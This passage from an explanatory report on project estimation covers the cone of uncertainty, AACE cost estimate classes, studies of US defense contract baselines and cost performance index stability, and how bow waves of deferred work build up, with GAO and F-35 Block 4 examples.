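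### How the cone's defenders replied

McConnell responds to data like Little's by saying that the cone shows the best accuracy anyone can achieve. Construx describes the uncertainty on a badly controlled project as a "cloud" that lasts until the end. In an interview with Software Engineering Radio, McConnell said that the cone shows what is possible on a healthy project, where the team deals with the largest uncertainties first, but that many teams leave the hardest problems until last.

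This defense is consistent with the Landmark results, but it makes the cone very hard to refute, because any project whose estimates don't converge can be classed as a cloud instead of a healthy project. A fair test would require judging how well each project was run before knowing its outcome. The "best case" reading is also hard to reconcile with Boehm's footnote, since an 80 percent range allows one estimate in five to fall outside it.

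McConnell's explanation of why uncertainty falls is more useful than the numbers. He argues that the uncertainty is in the project, so another week spent on the estimate doesn't reduce it much. It falls when the team decides what the product will do and, just as importantly, what it won't do. If so, a planning package becomes easier to estimate only when earlier work settles something it depends on, however close its start date is. A team that has postponed every hard design decision will reach month 9 with a planning package as vague as it was in month 1, and will have to write a detailed plan anyway because the work is about to start.

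According to Construx, teams that define requirements only at the start of each short iteration go through a small cone of uncertainty in every iteration. A few days of work may reduce the ratio between the high and low estimates from 4 to 1.6, but the team cannot predict what it will deliver several iterations later, at what cost or by when. Construx suggests, as a compromise, defining most requirements in the first 30 percent of the schedule and then working in iterations, with estimates accurate to about ±25 percent.

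### Bias and spread

Estimates can be scattered widely around the true figure, or they can be consistently too low or too high, and these errors need different remedies. A wider range accounts for scatter but is a clumsy way to deal with consistent bias, because the whole range is in the wrong place.

Bossavit finds the cone's symmetry implausible, since software projects are late much more often than early. Eveleens's research with Chris Verhoef on three sets of software projects gives a more mixed picture:

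| Projects | What managers forecast | Usual direction | Median deviation from actual | "Successful" projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 867 | Total cost | Too high | 233% | 67% |
| 140 | Total cost | Roughly centered | 12% | 59% |
| 121 | Total duration | Too low | 21% | 5.8% |

The last group is evidently the Landmark data. The final column uses the definition of the Standish Group, a research firm whose reports on failed software projects are widely quoted, and counts a project as successful if it stayed within its initial forecast. The organization with by far the worst forecasts did best by that standard, because its managers wanted a high success rate and added enormous safety margins to get one. The organization with the most accurate forecasts missed its targets in about four cases out of ten, as expected when forecasts are near the middle of the possible outcomes. Eveleens concludes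 that such success rates are meaningless for comparing organizations. They are equally poor evidence of how uncertain early estimates are.

Eveleens's cyclist example shows that forecasts can be biased even when the forecaster doesn't lack knowledge. If the cyclist's partner asks for a time and the cyclist wants to be sure of keeping it, the three forecasts might be 10, 18 and 13 hours. If the cyclist wants to sound encouraging, the forecasts might be 6, 12 and 10.5 hours. A manager seeking approval for a project has similar reasons to bias the estimates.

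Bias may also show up as a series of revisions in the same direction. Thomas, in *The Science of Uncertainty*, describes a new arrivals facility at Seattle-Tacoma airport whose budget estimate was $300 million in 2013, $608 million in 2015 and $968 million in 2018. The estimate roughly doubled, then rose another 59 percent. An independent panel blamed scope creep and construction costs as well as estimation errors, so the increases don't measure bias alone.

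#### Why bias is worse for a large program

Scatter partly cancels when a program contains many separate blocks of work, but bias doesn't. Suppose a contractor has nine planning packages with budgets of 10 units each, and the cost of each one typically misses its budget by 3 units in either direction (strictly, a standard deviation of 3). If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

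$$\sqrt{9} \times 3 = 9 \text{ units},$$

or 10 percent of the total budget of 90, compared with 30 percent for a single package. If each package will also cost 2 units more than its budget on average, the total will be 18 units too low. Dividing the work into 90 smaller packages would reduce the scatter further and leave the 18 units untouched. A shared cause, such as a shortage of welders, has a similar effect because it raises the cost of many packages at once.

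Simulations built up from individual tasks can therefore give a reassuringly narrow range for the total. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning* reports that, in ammonia plant construction, such simulations often missed rare but very expensive outcomes and significantly underestimated the results. The article uses pipeline projects to argue that natural variation and noise matter more than bias in project planning. Whether variation or bias matters more probably depends on the organization, as it did in Eveleens's three groups, so a contractor has to look at its own record.

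### AACE International's five classes

AACE International, a professional association for cost engineers, takes a different approach to early estimates. It classifies them by how much the estimator knew about the project. The association published four estimate types in 1958. In 1997 it replaced them with five classes, to match the stages at which companies in the process industries approve spending. Document 18R-97 applies the classes to plants that make chemicals, petrochemicals and similar products. Christensen and Dysert (2011), in *Cost Estimate Classification System*, give these figures:

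| Class | Project definition complete | Typical use | Low end of range | High end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | Screening concepts | −20% to −50% | +30% to +100% |
| 4 | 1–15% | Feasibility study | −15% to −30% | +20% to +50% |
| 3 | 10–40% | Authorizing a budget | −10% to −20% | +10% to +30% |
| 2 | 30–75% | Cost control or bidding | −5% to −15% | +5% to +20% |
| 1 | 65–100% | Checking an estimate or bidding | −3% to −10% | +3% to +15% |

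That is the November 2011 revision. AACE International has since issued a newer edition, *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020), which estimators should use for current work.

The percentages at the right show how far the actual cost typically differs from the estimate, with about 80 percent confidence. Each end is a range because some projects are riskier than others. For a Class 5 estimate of $100 million, the actual cost might be between $80 million and $130 million on a familiar kind of plant, and between $50 million and $200 million on a difficult one. For a Class 3 estimate of the same amount, it might be between $90 million and $110 million on the familiar plant, and between $80 million and $130 million on the difficult one. These figures apply after the estimator has added a contingency that gives roughly even odds of an overrun.

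#### The class depends on definition

An estimate's class depends only on how well the project is defined. People often use the table backwards and call an estimate "Class 3" because they believe it is accurate to within 20 or 30 percent. The percentage of definition is also only a rough guide, and the estimator is supposed to check the state of particular documents. For Class 5, the main parties need only have agreed on a simple block diagram of the process, while for Class 3, engineers must have issued the piping and instrument diagrams for design.

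An estimate therefore keeps its class however far the final cost differs from it. An estimate made from a block diagram stays in Class 5 even if it matches the final cost exactly, and an estimator can't improve its class by working harder on the same drawings. Christensen and Dysert point out that a Class 5 estimate for a repeat of an existing plant may be as accurate as a Class 3 estimate for a plant with new technology. The standards body ASTM also classifies estimates primarily by the degree of project definition, in a standard that was active in 2024.

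#### How the ranges compare with actual overruns

AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) states that extensive research on past projects supports its accuracy ranges for the process industries, while the ranges for less-studied industries rest more on a consensus of reviewers. It also warns against treating any range as a target. On complex projects, or in companies with weak project systems, the high end may be more than twice the published value, so a Class 3 estimate with a nominal upper limit of +30 percent could overrun by more than 60 percent.

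Projects in general also exceed their cost estimates more than the table might suggest. According to McGraw Hill's *Solving for Project Risk Management*, average cost growth is 30 to 50 percent in many applications, and in most fields at least one project in seven more than doubles in cost. If an 80 percent range leaves out equal shares at each end, only one project in ten should exceed its upper limit. Even the widest Class 5 range has an upper limit of double the estimate, so no more than one project in ten should more than double in cost, compared with the reported one in seven.

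The AACE table's ranges assume a fixed scope and an adequate contingency, while general records of cost growth include projects that expanded or started with optimistic budgets. This comparison is therefore not a fair test of the table. The exclusions still matter to whoever pays the final bill, because a range that holds only if the project doesn't change will be too narrow for most real budgets.

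### Coarse plans or wider ranges

These records support wider ranges for early budgets, because Little's results, the AACE research and the general figures on cost growth all show errors far too large for a single number to convey. The records also support moving the central estimate when past projects show a consistent bias. For an estimate on the first day of a project, McConnell suggests comparing the project with finished ones of about the same size, which requires no task list, and treating the result as possibly wrong by a factor of two.

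These records support coarse plans less directly. None of them compares projects that planned distant work in detail with projects that didn't, and an uncertain cost doesn't by itself make a detailed plan useless. Listing the steps in a difficult test may reveal a missing permit even if the cost of the test remains a guess.

The better argument comes from the AACE principle that the quality of an estimate is limited by how well the project is defined. In all the industries the association covers, a project's work breakdown and master schedule should be defined by the time of a Class 3 estimate. Before then, planners may have little to put in a detailed plan. The Australian electricity company Western Power appears to follow this logic. Its Class 5 and Class 4 estimates give a total with no breakdown of hours or costs, and it adds a work breakdown structure at Class 3.

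By this reasoning, planners should base the level of detail on how well the work is defined, and distance in time is only a rough substitute. GAO likewise advises scheduling distant work in detail when it is already well defined. AACE International allows parts of a project to be in different classes but cautions about parts that depend on each other. If a plant is at Class 3 but its power and water supplies are only at Class 4, later decisions about the supplies may force changes to the plant. A contractor has the same problem when detailed work packages share an interface with a vague planning package.

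The association expects the scope of work decades away to change. Unless somebody will keep an estimate for such work up to date, the association recommends labeling the estimate "Class 10" or leaving it unclassified, with no accuracy range.

Earned-value rules require a single budget for each planning package, so a range of likely costs fits better in the forecast than in the baseline. Suppose the later packages on a contract have a budget of 60 units, and similar work has cost 10 percent more than its budget on average, with most results between 10 percent under and 40 percent over. The contractor can leave the budget at 60, forecast 66 and tell the customer that the likely range is 54 to 84. The customer would then know, before detailed planning of those packages, that a management reserve of 5 to 10 percent of the contract wouldn't cover the top of the range.

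AACE's system also limits how much money depends on a poor estimate. At Class 5, decision-makers approve only enough spending to define the project better, and in most industries they can reasonably commit the full amount at Class 3. McConnell similarly advises software organizations to delay firm commitments until about 30 percent of the way through a project. A US defense contract authorizes the whole scope at the start, so the customer doesn't get the same chance to stop, even if the plan is coarse or the estimate is a range that reflects the real uncertainty.

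## Statistical studies of defense contracts whose baselines were changed

US defense rules discourage contractors from changing a baseline often, but allow a new one when the old one can no longer be met. If the rules are right, contracts with unstable budgets should overrun more, and contracts that get a realistic new baseline should do better afterwards. Researchers, many of them at the Air Force Institute of Technology, have looked for both effects in the performance reports that contractors send to the Defense Department. They have mostly found neither, partly because the figures in those reports are poorly suited to detecting them.

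### Unstable budgets and overruns

In the largest test, *Does a rubber baseline guarantee cost overruns on defense acquisition contracts?*, Christensen and Gordon (1998) examined more than 400 contracts. They measured baseline instability by the number of significant changes to each contract's budget and by the budget's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its average), then compared both measures with the cost and schedule performance indices. Using two statistical methods, they found no significant relationship between an unstable baseline and overruns, regardless of the contract's type or which service managed it.

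Both measures mix harmless changes with worrying ones. Suppose a contract's budget is 100, 100, 110 and 130 units in four successive reports. The average is 110, the standard deviation about 12 and the coefficient of variation about 11 percent. These figures are the same whether the customer ordered 30 units of new work or approved 30 units of extra budget for the old work. New work comes with its own budget, so it need not hurt performance, while extra budget for old work is an admission of an overrun.

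The measures may also miss the rubber baseline in the study's title, in which a manager moves budget from later work into finished work. This leaves the total budget unchanged. If Christensen and Gordon calculated their measures from total budgets, as seems likely, such a contract would have no budget changes and a coefficient of zero. The transfer also raises the cost performance index (CPI), so an unstable contract with an overrun could enter the data as a stable one without an overrun.

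The study is therefore better evidence against the excuse that contract changes cause overruns, which contractors and program offices often make, than against the rules on rubber baselines. Christensen and Gordon conclude that such changes are "not compelling rationale for cost overruns".

### Four missile-defense contracts

*Single Point Adjustments* (Bachman, 2001) examined four of the 13 active projects that were reporting earned value to the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. In each, the contractor had made a single point adjustment, a baseline change that resets variances to zero. Bachman forecast the final cost before and after the adjustment with three versions of the formula used earlier, each dividing the budget for the remaining work by a different performance factor: the CPI, a weighted average of the cost and schedule indices (0.8 CPI + 0.2 SPI), or the product of the two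 (CPI × SPI). On a contract that is both late and over budget, the CPI usually gives the lowest forecast and the product the highest, so analysts treat the results as a range.

| Contract | Variances reset | Forecast before | Forecast just after | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, over $100 million | Cost and schedule | 21.4–63.3% over budget | 0.8–1.6% over | 1.5–1.9% over after 13 months |
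| Subcontract, over $400 million | Cost only | 9.1–10.4% over | 0.1–1.5% over | 10.6–13.1% over after about two months |
| Weapon upgrade, over $400 million | Schedule only | 4.8–6.8% over | 4.4–4.7% over | 5.8–6.6% over after four months |
| Integration study, $50 million | Cost and schedule | 4.0–4.2% under | On budget | 5.3–5.8% over after three months |

#### Why the range collapses

The software contract's figures show how this happens. For every 100 units of budget, the team had earned 33.5 units and spent about 40.7, when the plan called for about 50.9 units of work. The CPI was therefore 0.824 and the SPI 0.658. With 66.5 units of work left, the three forecasts are

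$$40.7 + \frac{66.5}{0.824} \approx 121, \qquad 40.7 + \frac{66.5}{0.791} \approx 125, \qquad 40.7 + \frac{66.5}{0.542} \approx 163.$$

If the contractor had reset both variances at that point, planned value, earned value and actual cost would all have been 40.7. Both indices would have been exactly 1, and so would all three performance factors. Every version of the formula would then have given

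$$40.7 + \frac{100 - 40.7}{1} = 100.$$

The same thing would happen on any contract, however badly it was going. The formulas forecast an overrun only if past performance differs from the plan, and a full reset removes that difference from the data. The contractor actually made the adjustment about two months later, and the first forecasts afterwards were slightly over budget, presumably because they included some new work.

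Resetting only the schedule variance changes the forecasts less. The SPI becomes 1, so the CPI and the product of the two indices give the same forecast, as they did on the weapon upgrade. The weighted average gives a slightly lower forecast because it combines a poor CPI with an SPI of 1.

#### Whether the new forecasts were right

They may have been on the software contract. The forecasts were still within 2 percent of the budget when the work was 88 percent complete. But the contractor's workload had also been reduced just after the adjustment, so the remaining budget had less work to cover.

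On the subcontract, by contrast, the contractor was openly predicting a cost of twice the budget when the adjustment cut the overrun forecast by the formulas to almost nothing. At that point the team had completed work worth about 61 percent of the budget and spent about the same amount. About two months later it had completed 78.1 percent and spent 86.4 percent. It had therefore spent about 25.3 percent of the budget on work worth 17.1 percent, an efficiency of 0.68, though the cumulative CPI was still 0.90. The customer and contractor then settled the outstanding questions of scope and funding, increased the budget by 150 percent and adjusted the figures again. The formulas now gave a final cost 1 to 2 percent under budget. Five months later they gave an overrun of 4 to 7 percent.

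A reset can also make a good contract look worse, as it did with the integration study. The government saw that the study was running about 4 percent under budget and limited its funding to the lower forecast, without removing any work. The contractor responded by reclassifying about $1.4 million of finished work as unfinished, which eliminated its favorable variances. Within three months the formulas forecast an overrun of more than 5 percent, but the project finished 4 percent under budget.

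Bachman chose these contracts to show different kinds of adjustment and warns against drawing statistical conclusions from them. He also argues that the contractors on the subcontract and the weapon upgrade made their adjustments to support lower forecasts. The timing is consistent with that motive but can't establish it. He recommends that contracts require the customer's agreement before a contractor resets its variances. The strongest reason for this is the arithmetic of the collapse, which doesn't depend on the sample or the contractors' motives.

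### Does the cost index settle at 20 percent?

These forecasting formulas are useful only if past efficiency predicts future efficiency well. Earned-value handbooks often support this assumption with a rule of thumb that the cumulative CPI hardly changes once a contract is 20 percent complete. If that is true, a contractor with a CPI of 0.8 at that point is unlikely to finish within its original budget, and an early request for a new baseline is easier to justify.

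The rule comes mainly from *Cost Performance Index Stability* (Christensen and Heise, 1993), which studied 155 contracts from 44 programs. Christensen and Heise called a contract's cost performance index (CPI) stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from then until the end differed by less than 0.2. By this test, 134 contracts (86 percent) were stable from the 20 percent point and 153 from the halfway point. The index also tended to get worse, with fitted trend lines sloping downward for 126 of the 155 contracts. Analysts therefore often treat the forecast from the CPI as a minimum for the final cost.

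Christensen and Heise acknowledge that much of this stability is arithmetic. Each month's work is a smaller share of the cumulative total than the last, so it can move the index less. The 95-unit contract has earned 38 units for 47.5 spent. If the team did its next 10 units of work exactly on budget, the cumulative CPI would rise only from 0.80 to 0.83. Most contracts have a stable cumulative index even though their current efficiency swings widely. When Christensen and Heise calculated the index over three months at a time, only 10 of the 155 contracts were stable even after the halfway point.

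They also found that the index settled later when the customer had added a lot of new work, at 16 percent complete on average compared with 10 percent for the other contracts. The gap was larger for cost-plus development contracts, at 23 percent compared with 8. Christensen and Gordon studied how badly contracts performed, not how soon their indices settled, so the two findings are compatible. A changing baseline may make an early forecast less reliable without changing the average overrun.

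#### How the rule changed

Later writers usually gave a stricter version of the test, in which the index must change by no more than 0.10 from its value at 20 percent complete. An index that falls steadily from 1.00 to 0.85 passes the original test, since its range is 0.15, but fails the stricter one. Christensen and Templin (2002) also overstate the original finding in *EAC Evaluation Methods*. They write that the range was below 0.2 on every contract in the 1993 study, although 21 of the 155 had failed at the 20 percent point.

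In *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (2015), Petter, Ritschel and White applied both tests to 209 contracts from 1987 to 2012. At 20 percent complete, 83 percent of the contracts passed the range test, close to the 1993 result, but only 56 percent had an index that stayed within 0.10 of its final value. That share didn't reach 80 percent until the contracts were 55 percent complete. The stricter test is more useful for forecasting, because a manager at the 20 percent point can't know whether the current index is near the top or the bottom of its eventual range.

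These studies left out contracts with over target baselines. Petter and colleagues found 165 such contracts among the 822 they started with, or about one in five. Excluding them makes sense because a reset interrupts the cumulative figures, but a manager can't tell at 20 percent complete whether a contract will need a new baseline later. If a fifth of all contracts get one, and each of those counts as unstable, the share that passes the range test falls from 83 to 66 percent, and the share that passes the stricter test falls from 56 to 45 percent.

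It is also less clear than it once was that the index gets worse. Christensen and Templin compared its average value at 20 percent complete with its average at the end of the contract, for 240 contracts in three groups:

| Contracts | Number | Average CPI at 20% | Average final CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by the end of 1991 | 147 | 0.996 | 0.951 |
| Started before and finished after | 41 | 0.990 | 0.896 |
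| Started after 1991 | 52 | 0.977 | 0.964 |

The decline in the last group was too small to be statistically significant. Christensen and Templin speculate that reforms made after the Defense Department canceled the Navy's A-12 bomber in 1991 improved performance. But the last group included only contracts that started after 1991 and were more than 80 percent complete by the time of the study, which excluded the longest contracts. The middle group, which probably contains many long contracts, had the largest decline. Development contracts in the last group still got significantly worse, and the group's final results were not significantly better than the oldest group's.

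#### Forecasts of final cost

A forecast can take longer to stabilize than the index it is based on. In *Revisiting reliability of estimates at completion for department of defense contracts*, Kim, White and colleagues (2019) started with 451 modern contracts and advised caution about forecasts until slightly past the halfway point. They also found larger errors on contracts whose work breakdown structure had no more than two levels. This is rare evidence linking a coarse breakdown with poor forecasts, although the number of levels isn't the same as the amount of detail in the plan. Kim's earlier thesis, *An Analysis of the Estimate at Complete for Department of Defense Contracts* (2018), found that forecasts came within 5 percent of the final cost once contracts were about 70 percent complete.

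Long development efforts are harder to forecast. In *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts*, Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) studied 27 efforts that lasted at least five years. Forecasts stayed within 10 percent of the final cost only once the work was about 70 percent complete, whichever index the formula used. The sample was small, but it didn't exclude contracts with over target baselines. Vuu and colleagues mention one program whose forecast changed by billions of dollars between monthly reports.

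Some of these errors come from added work rather than inefficiency. If a contract with a budget of 100 units performs exactly to plan and the customer later adds 30 units of work, the CPI is 1.0 throughout, but the early forecast of 100 is 23 percent below the final cost of 130. Many such changes over a long contract can make the forecast badly wrong even when the CPI is stable.

The 20 percent rule is still used despite these results, and is now partly a convention, like the six-month planning window. *Distribution Comparisons of EAC Cost Growth* (2025), published in the same issue of the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal* as Vuu's article, uses 20 percent as a cutoff for early forecasts, though it notes that Kim's work suggests a later point.

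### What happens after an over target baseline

Jack (2010), in *Contract over Target Baseline (OTB) Effect on Earned Value Management's Cost Performance*, tested whether a new baseline improves performance by comparing the slope of the cumulative CPI before and after it. Jack found no statistically significant change and concluded that, for the contracts studied, the investment in a new baseline had not significantly improved cost performance.

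The cumulative CPI is poorly suited to this purpose because even a real improvement changes it slowly. If the contractor eliminates all of its old variances, the index restarts at 1.0 and then falls if the team works at an efficiency of 0.9, even if that is an improvement from 0.8. The new budgets distort the comparison in the other direction. On the example contract, a team that needed 71.25 units for the remaining work would have an efficiency of 0.8 under the old budgets and 1.0 under the new ones. Jack's result makes a large and general improvement less likely, but smaller benefits could easily be hidden.

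#### Forecasting with growth curves

Since resets distort the usual indices, analysts might do better with a forecast that doesn't use them. Trahan (2009), in *An Evaluation of Growth Models as Predictive Tools for Estimates at Completion*, tried growth curves, which follow the typical pattern of contract spending: slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the end. One of them, the Gompertz curve, has the form

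$$G(X) = \alpha\, e^{-e^{\beta - \gamma X}},$$

where $X$ is the share of the contract's time that has passed, and past contracts supply the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The forecast adds the spending that the curve predicts for the rest of the contract to the money already spent:

$$EAC = ACWP + \left[G(1) - G(X)\right] \times BAC.$$

In an invented example, the 95-unit contract is halfway through its schedule, and the curve predicts spending of 45 percent of the budget by that point and 105 percent by the end. The difference is 60 percent of the budget, so the forecast is 47.5 + 0.60 × 95, or 104.5.

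Each of Trahan's three growth models came closer to the final cost than three index-based methods on 63 to 79 percent of contracts with over target baselines, depending on the model and the phase of the contract. This is probably because the growth models' formula contains neither planned value nor earned value, so a single point adjustment leaves the forecast unchanged. The formula does contain the total budget, which rises when the customer approves an over target baseline. The percentages don't measure how much closer the growth models were. For contracts in general, Trahan found no single best method.

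#### Predicting which contracts will need one

Analysts could use Trahan's method earlier if they knew which contracts would eventually get a new baseline. Thickstun (2010), in *Predicting Over Target Baseline (OTB) Acquisition Contracts*, tried to predict this from 7,354 performance reports on 531 contracts dating from 1990 to 2005. About one contract in five had an over target baseline. Thickstun considered more than 75 possible predictors and built four statistical models, two for development and two for production, from 80 percent of the reports. The models then had to classify the rest:

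| Model | Reports tested | Reports followed by a new baseline | Correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, 5 predictors | 761 | 139 | 27 | 30 |
| Development, 6 predictors | 746 | 137 | 24 | 29 |
| Production, 5 predictors | 644 | 57 | 6 | 0 |
| Production, 7 predictors | 631 | 57 | 8 | 2 |

All four models missed at least 80 percent of the reports they were meant to catch. Thickstun compares their predictions to a coin flip and suggests that over target baselines may occur at random, since contractors can choose whether to propose one.

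The figures support a somewhat less bleak conclusion. Of the 57 reports flagged by the first development model, 27 (47 percent) were followed by a new baseline, compared with the 18 percent expected from picking reports at random. The models also flagged a report only when the estimated probability of a new baseline was above one half, a high threshold for an event that follows fewer than one report in five. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more false alarms.

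In another respect, the test was too easy. Thickstun set aside a random fifth of the reports instead of a fifth of the contracts, so the models had probably been trained on other reports from the same contracts. They might do worse on a new contract. A contract's figures probably give some warning of a new baseline, but not enough for an analyst to rely on.

### Why the studies can't settle the question

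In Thickstun's development models, contracts with low cost and schedule indices were more likely to get a new baseline. This is consistent with the rules, under which the customer is supposed to approve an over target baseline only when the old plan has failed. Because contractors don't set up new baselines at random, a simple comparison of contracts with and without them would make new baselines look harmful even if they had no effect.

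Comparing each contract with its own past, as Jack did, avoids this problem but has a smaller one. Contractors tend to ask for a new baseline when performance is at its worst, so some recovery might have followed anyway. A better study would match each reprogrammed contract with one that had similar figures at the same stage but kept its old baseline. Such contracts probably exist, because reprogramming is optional.

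The data are also old. Christensen and Heise's contracts ended by 1991 and Thickstun's by 2005. At that time, the Defense Department required earned value on cost and incentive contracts above $20 million. Under today's higher threshold and software exemption, many contracts like these would not have to report earned value.

The most serious limitation of these studies is that they measure cost performance, while the official purpose of a new baseline is better information. A new baseline could serve that purpose without saving any money if it helped managers notice a new problem in month 30 instead of month 36. It could also lead the customer to cancel a hopeless contract. Petter and colleagues included only contracts that were at least 85 percent complete, and Christensen and Templin only those past 80 percent, so neither sample would include a contract canceled at the halfway point.

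Researchers could test the effect on information more directly with reports the department already holds. They could compare the contractor's forecasts from before and after the new baseline with the final cost, excluding any work the customer added later. If new baselines improve information as intended, the later forecasts should be closer to the final cost by more than the passage of time would explain.

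## Audits of individual programs: bow waves of deferred work and new baselines

Statistical studies of contracts rely on a few indices, which can hold steady while unfinished work piles up in later periods. An auditor can follow the work itself from one plan to the next. However, auditors usually examine a program closely because it is already in trouble, so their reports are good evidence of how work piles up and in what order things go wrong, but not of how common the problem is.

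Program managers call the pile a bow wave, after the water that a moving ship pushes up in front of it.

### How a bow wave forms

Take a project with 240 tasks of equal size and a plan to finish 10 a month for 24 months. The team actually finishes 8 a month. Its performance never gets worse, but the pace it needs to finish on time keeps rising:

| End of month | Tasks finished | Tasks left | Months left | Tasks needed per month | Needed rate ÷ achieved rate |
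|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 192 | 18 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 96 | 144 | 12 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 144 | 96 | 6 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 168 | 72 | 3 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 23 | 184 | 56 | 1 | 56 | 7.0 |

If a project has $N$ tasks and $T$ months, and the team finishes $a$ tasks a month, then after $t$ months the team needs a rate of

$$\frac{N - at}{T - t} = a + \frac{N - aT}{T - t}.$$

The term $N - aT$ is the number of tasks left at the deadline if the team keeps its current pace, which is 48 here. Spreading those tasks over the remaining months adds 2.7 tasks a month to the team's load after month 6, and 8 a month after month 18. A team might manage the smaller increase with overtime or a few more people, but few teams can double their output for the last six months. At its current pace of 8 tasks a month, the team will finish the project in month 30, and anyone with the task counts could have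 worked that out in month 6.

Teams also discover new work during a project. If a team finds one extra task each month, such as a repair after a failed test, 114 tasks are left after month 18, and the team needs to finish 19 a month just to clear those.

### How replanning hides it

Suppose the planners of a 24-month project detail three months of work at a time. Each quarter has 30 planned tasks, and the team finishes 24. Moving the six unfinished tasks to the next quarter would raise its total to 36 and make the problem plain. If the planners instead move them to the last quarter of the project, every earlier quarter begins with its original 30 tasks and nothing overdue. Meanwhile, the last quarter grows from 30 tasks to 54 after month 12, 66 after month 18 and 72 after month 21.

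Planners can naturally move a late task that isn't urgent into a distant period without intending to hide anything, because distant periods look empty when nobody has planned them in detail.

The last quarter may be a single planning package until shortly before it begins, so no one could count 66 tasks in it before then. GAO allows one activity in a distant package to represent several months of effort, or even a future contract or phase. In a simple count of activities, such a package has the same weight as a four-week task.

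Defense rules offer some protection because they require scope and budget to move together. If the planners follow them, the last package will contain the budget for 66 tasks in a period meant for 30. A reviewer who divides the budget by the number of months will see that the work needs more than twice the planned staff. If the planners move the tasks without the budget, this calculation won't reveal the overload either.

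The freeze period also keeps the variance on record in the baseline. But the working schedule, which shows when the team now expects to do each task, can still change freely, so a customer who reads only that schedule may never see the backlog.

### Warning measures

Defense schedulers use two ratios to catch the problem. The current execution index measures what share of the tasks due in a period, according to the latest schedule, the team finished. If the planners keep moving late tasks to the last quarter, the index is 24 out of 30, or 0.8, in each of the first seven quarters and only 24 out of 72, or 0.33, in the eighth. The baseline execution index divides all the tasks finished so far by all the tasks the baseline had due by now. After month 12 it is 96 out of 120, also 0.8.

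The two ratios diverge if the planners become more realistic about the near future. Suppose they start scheduling 24 tasks a quarter and the team finishes all of them. The current execution index rises to 1.0, but the baseline execution index stays at 0.8 and the project is as late as before. A high current index therefore shows only that the team can predict how much it will finish in the next few months.

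The baseline index also has weaknesses. It gives an easy task from next year the same weight as a late task on the critical path, so a team can raise the index by doing simple work first. It also stays at 0.8 from the first month to the 24th, while the rate the team needs rises from 10 tasks a month to an impossible number. Comparing the needed rate with the achieved rate, as in the last column of the table above, shows how fast the chance of recovery is falling.

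Replacing the baseline also resets the index. If the contractor lowers the number of tasks planned through month 12 from 120 to 96 and spreads the remaining 144 over the remaining year, the index returns to 1.0. At the same pace of work, the team will have completed 144 of 168 planned tasks by the end of month 18, and the index will be 0.86. An analyst who wants to see the whole bow wave has to keep a copy of the original baseline.

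Task counts can also reveal a front-loaded budget, which gives early tasks too much and later tasks too little. Suppose the 240 tasks have a total budget of 24,000 hours, an average of 100 each, but every task takes 120. If the manager budgets 120 hours for each of the first 120 tasks and 80 for each of the rest, the total is still 24,000. After month 12, the team has finished 96 tasks and both earned and spent 11,520 hours, so the cost performance index is 1.0, which indicates that the work is on budget. But the team has used 48 percent of the budget on 40 percent of the tasks. The remaining 144 tasks have a budget of 12,480 hours and will take 17,280.

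A gap like that is a good reason to ask how the planners set the later budgets, but it isn't proof, because the later tasks may really be smaller.

### Delivery dates that don't move

A distant milestone can hide a bow wave of deferred work longer than a task list can. If managers postpone a test by eight months but keep the delivery date, the official schedule still shows the program on time but leaves eight fewer months for the work after the test.

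GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of July 2026 found this pattern in several of the 32 major programs it examined that were between the start of development and early production. Over the previous year, two programs had officially delayed their initial operational capability, the point at which some units can use and maintain the system, by more than 12 months. Another eight had delayed events that lead up to it, such as operational testing or the decision to begin full-rate production. GAO expects more delays to delivery dates.

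A year earlier, six programs had official delays of that size. Anyone looking only at delivery dates would have concluded that schedules were becoming more reliable.

The Columbia-class submarine program estimates that its first submarine is at least 18 months behind the contracted delivery date, but its data show initial capability only six months late. The original schedule may have left spare time between the two events. If it didn't, the Navy would have to do the work between delivery and initial capability a year faster than planned.

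GAO's assessment is less affected by selection than a typical audit because it covers the Defense Department's most expensive programs whether or not they are in trouble. Eight out of 32 is therefore a rough sign that expensive weapons programs fairly commonly let the milestones leading to a delivery date slip. That rate can't be applied to ordinary projects, and some of the eight may have had enough slack to absorb the delay. The 32 also include programs with no published delivery date, so outsiders can't compare their milestones against one.

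### The F-35's Block 4

The F-35 is a fighter aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. Block 4 is a package of upgrades to the aircraft's weapons, electronic warfare, communications and navigation. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports on it every year.

According to Defense One (2025), Block 4 software is meant to fix deficiencies in the aircraft as well as add capabilities. Some unfinished work from the original development program therefore probably moved into the upgrade, where it shared developers and test aircraft with the new features.

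In 2018, the F-35 program counted 66 Block 4 capabilities, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise* (2025). The Defense Post reports that the last full cost estimate, from 2021, was $16.5 billion. By September 2025, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) put the cost at over $6 billion more than the original estimate and completion at least five years later than originally planned.

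#### Three software releases

The test office's records show how the delay built up. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, compares the last three versions of the software for aircraft with the older computers:

| Version | Test iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
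| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not yet released | No |

Version 30R06 was five months late but complete. The team released version 30R07 in the month planned, partly by delivering less, so release dates alone would give a misleading picture of recovery. Version 30R08 was more than two years late by the end of the period and would still lack some of its planned capabilities. The program had not decided whether to produce another version for these aircraft after 30R08, so there was no later release in which to include some of the missing capabilities.

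Rework added to the backlog. In fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports against 30R08, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. They classed six of the reports as the most severe kind. This rework is like the extra task that arrives each month in the earlier example, except that nobody can give a steady rate for it.

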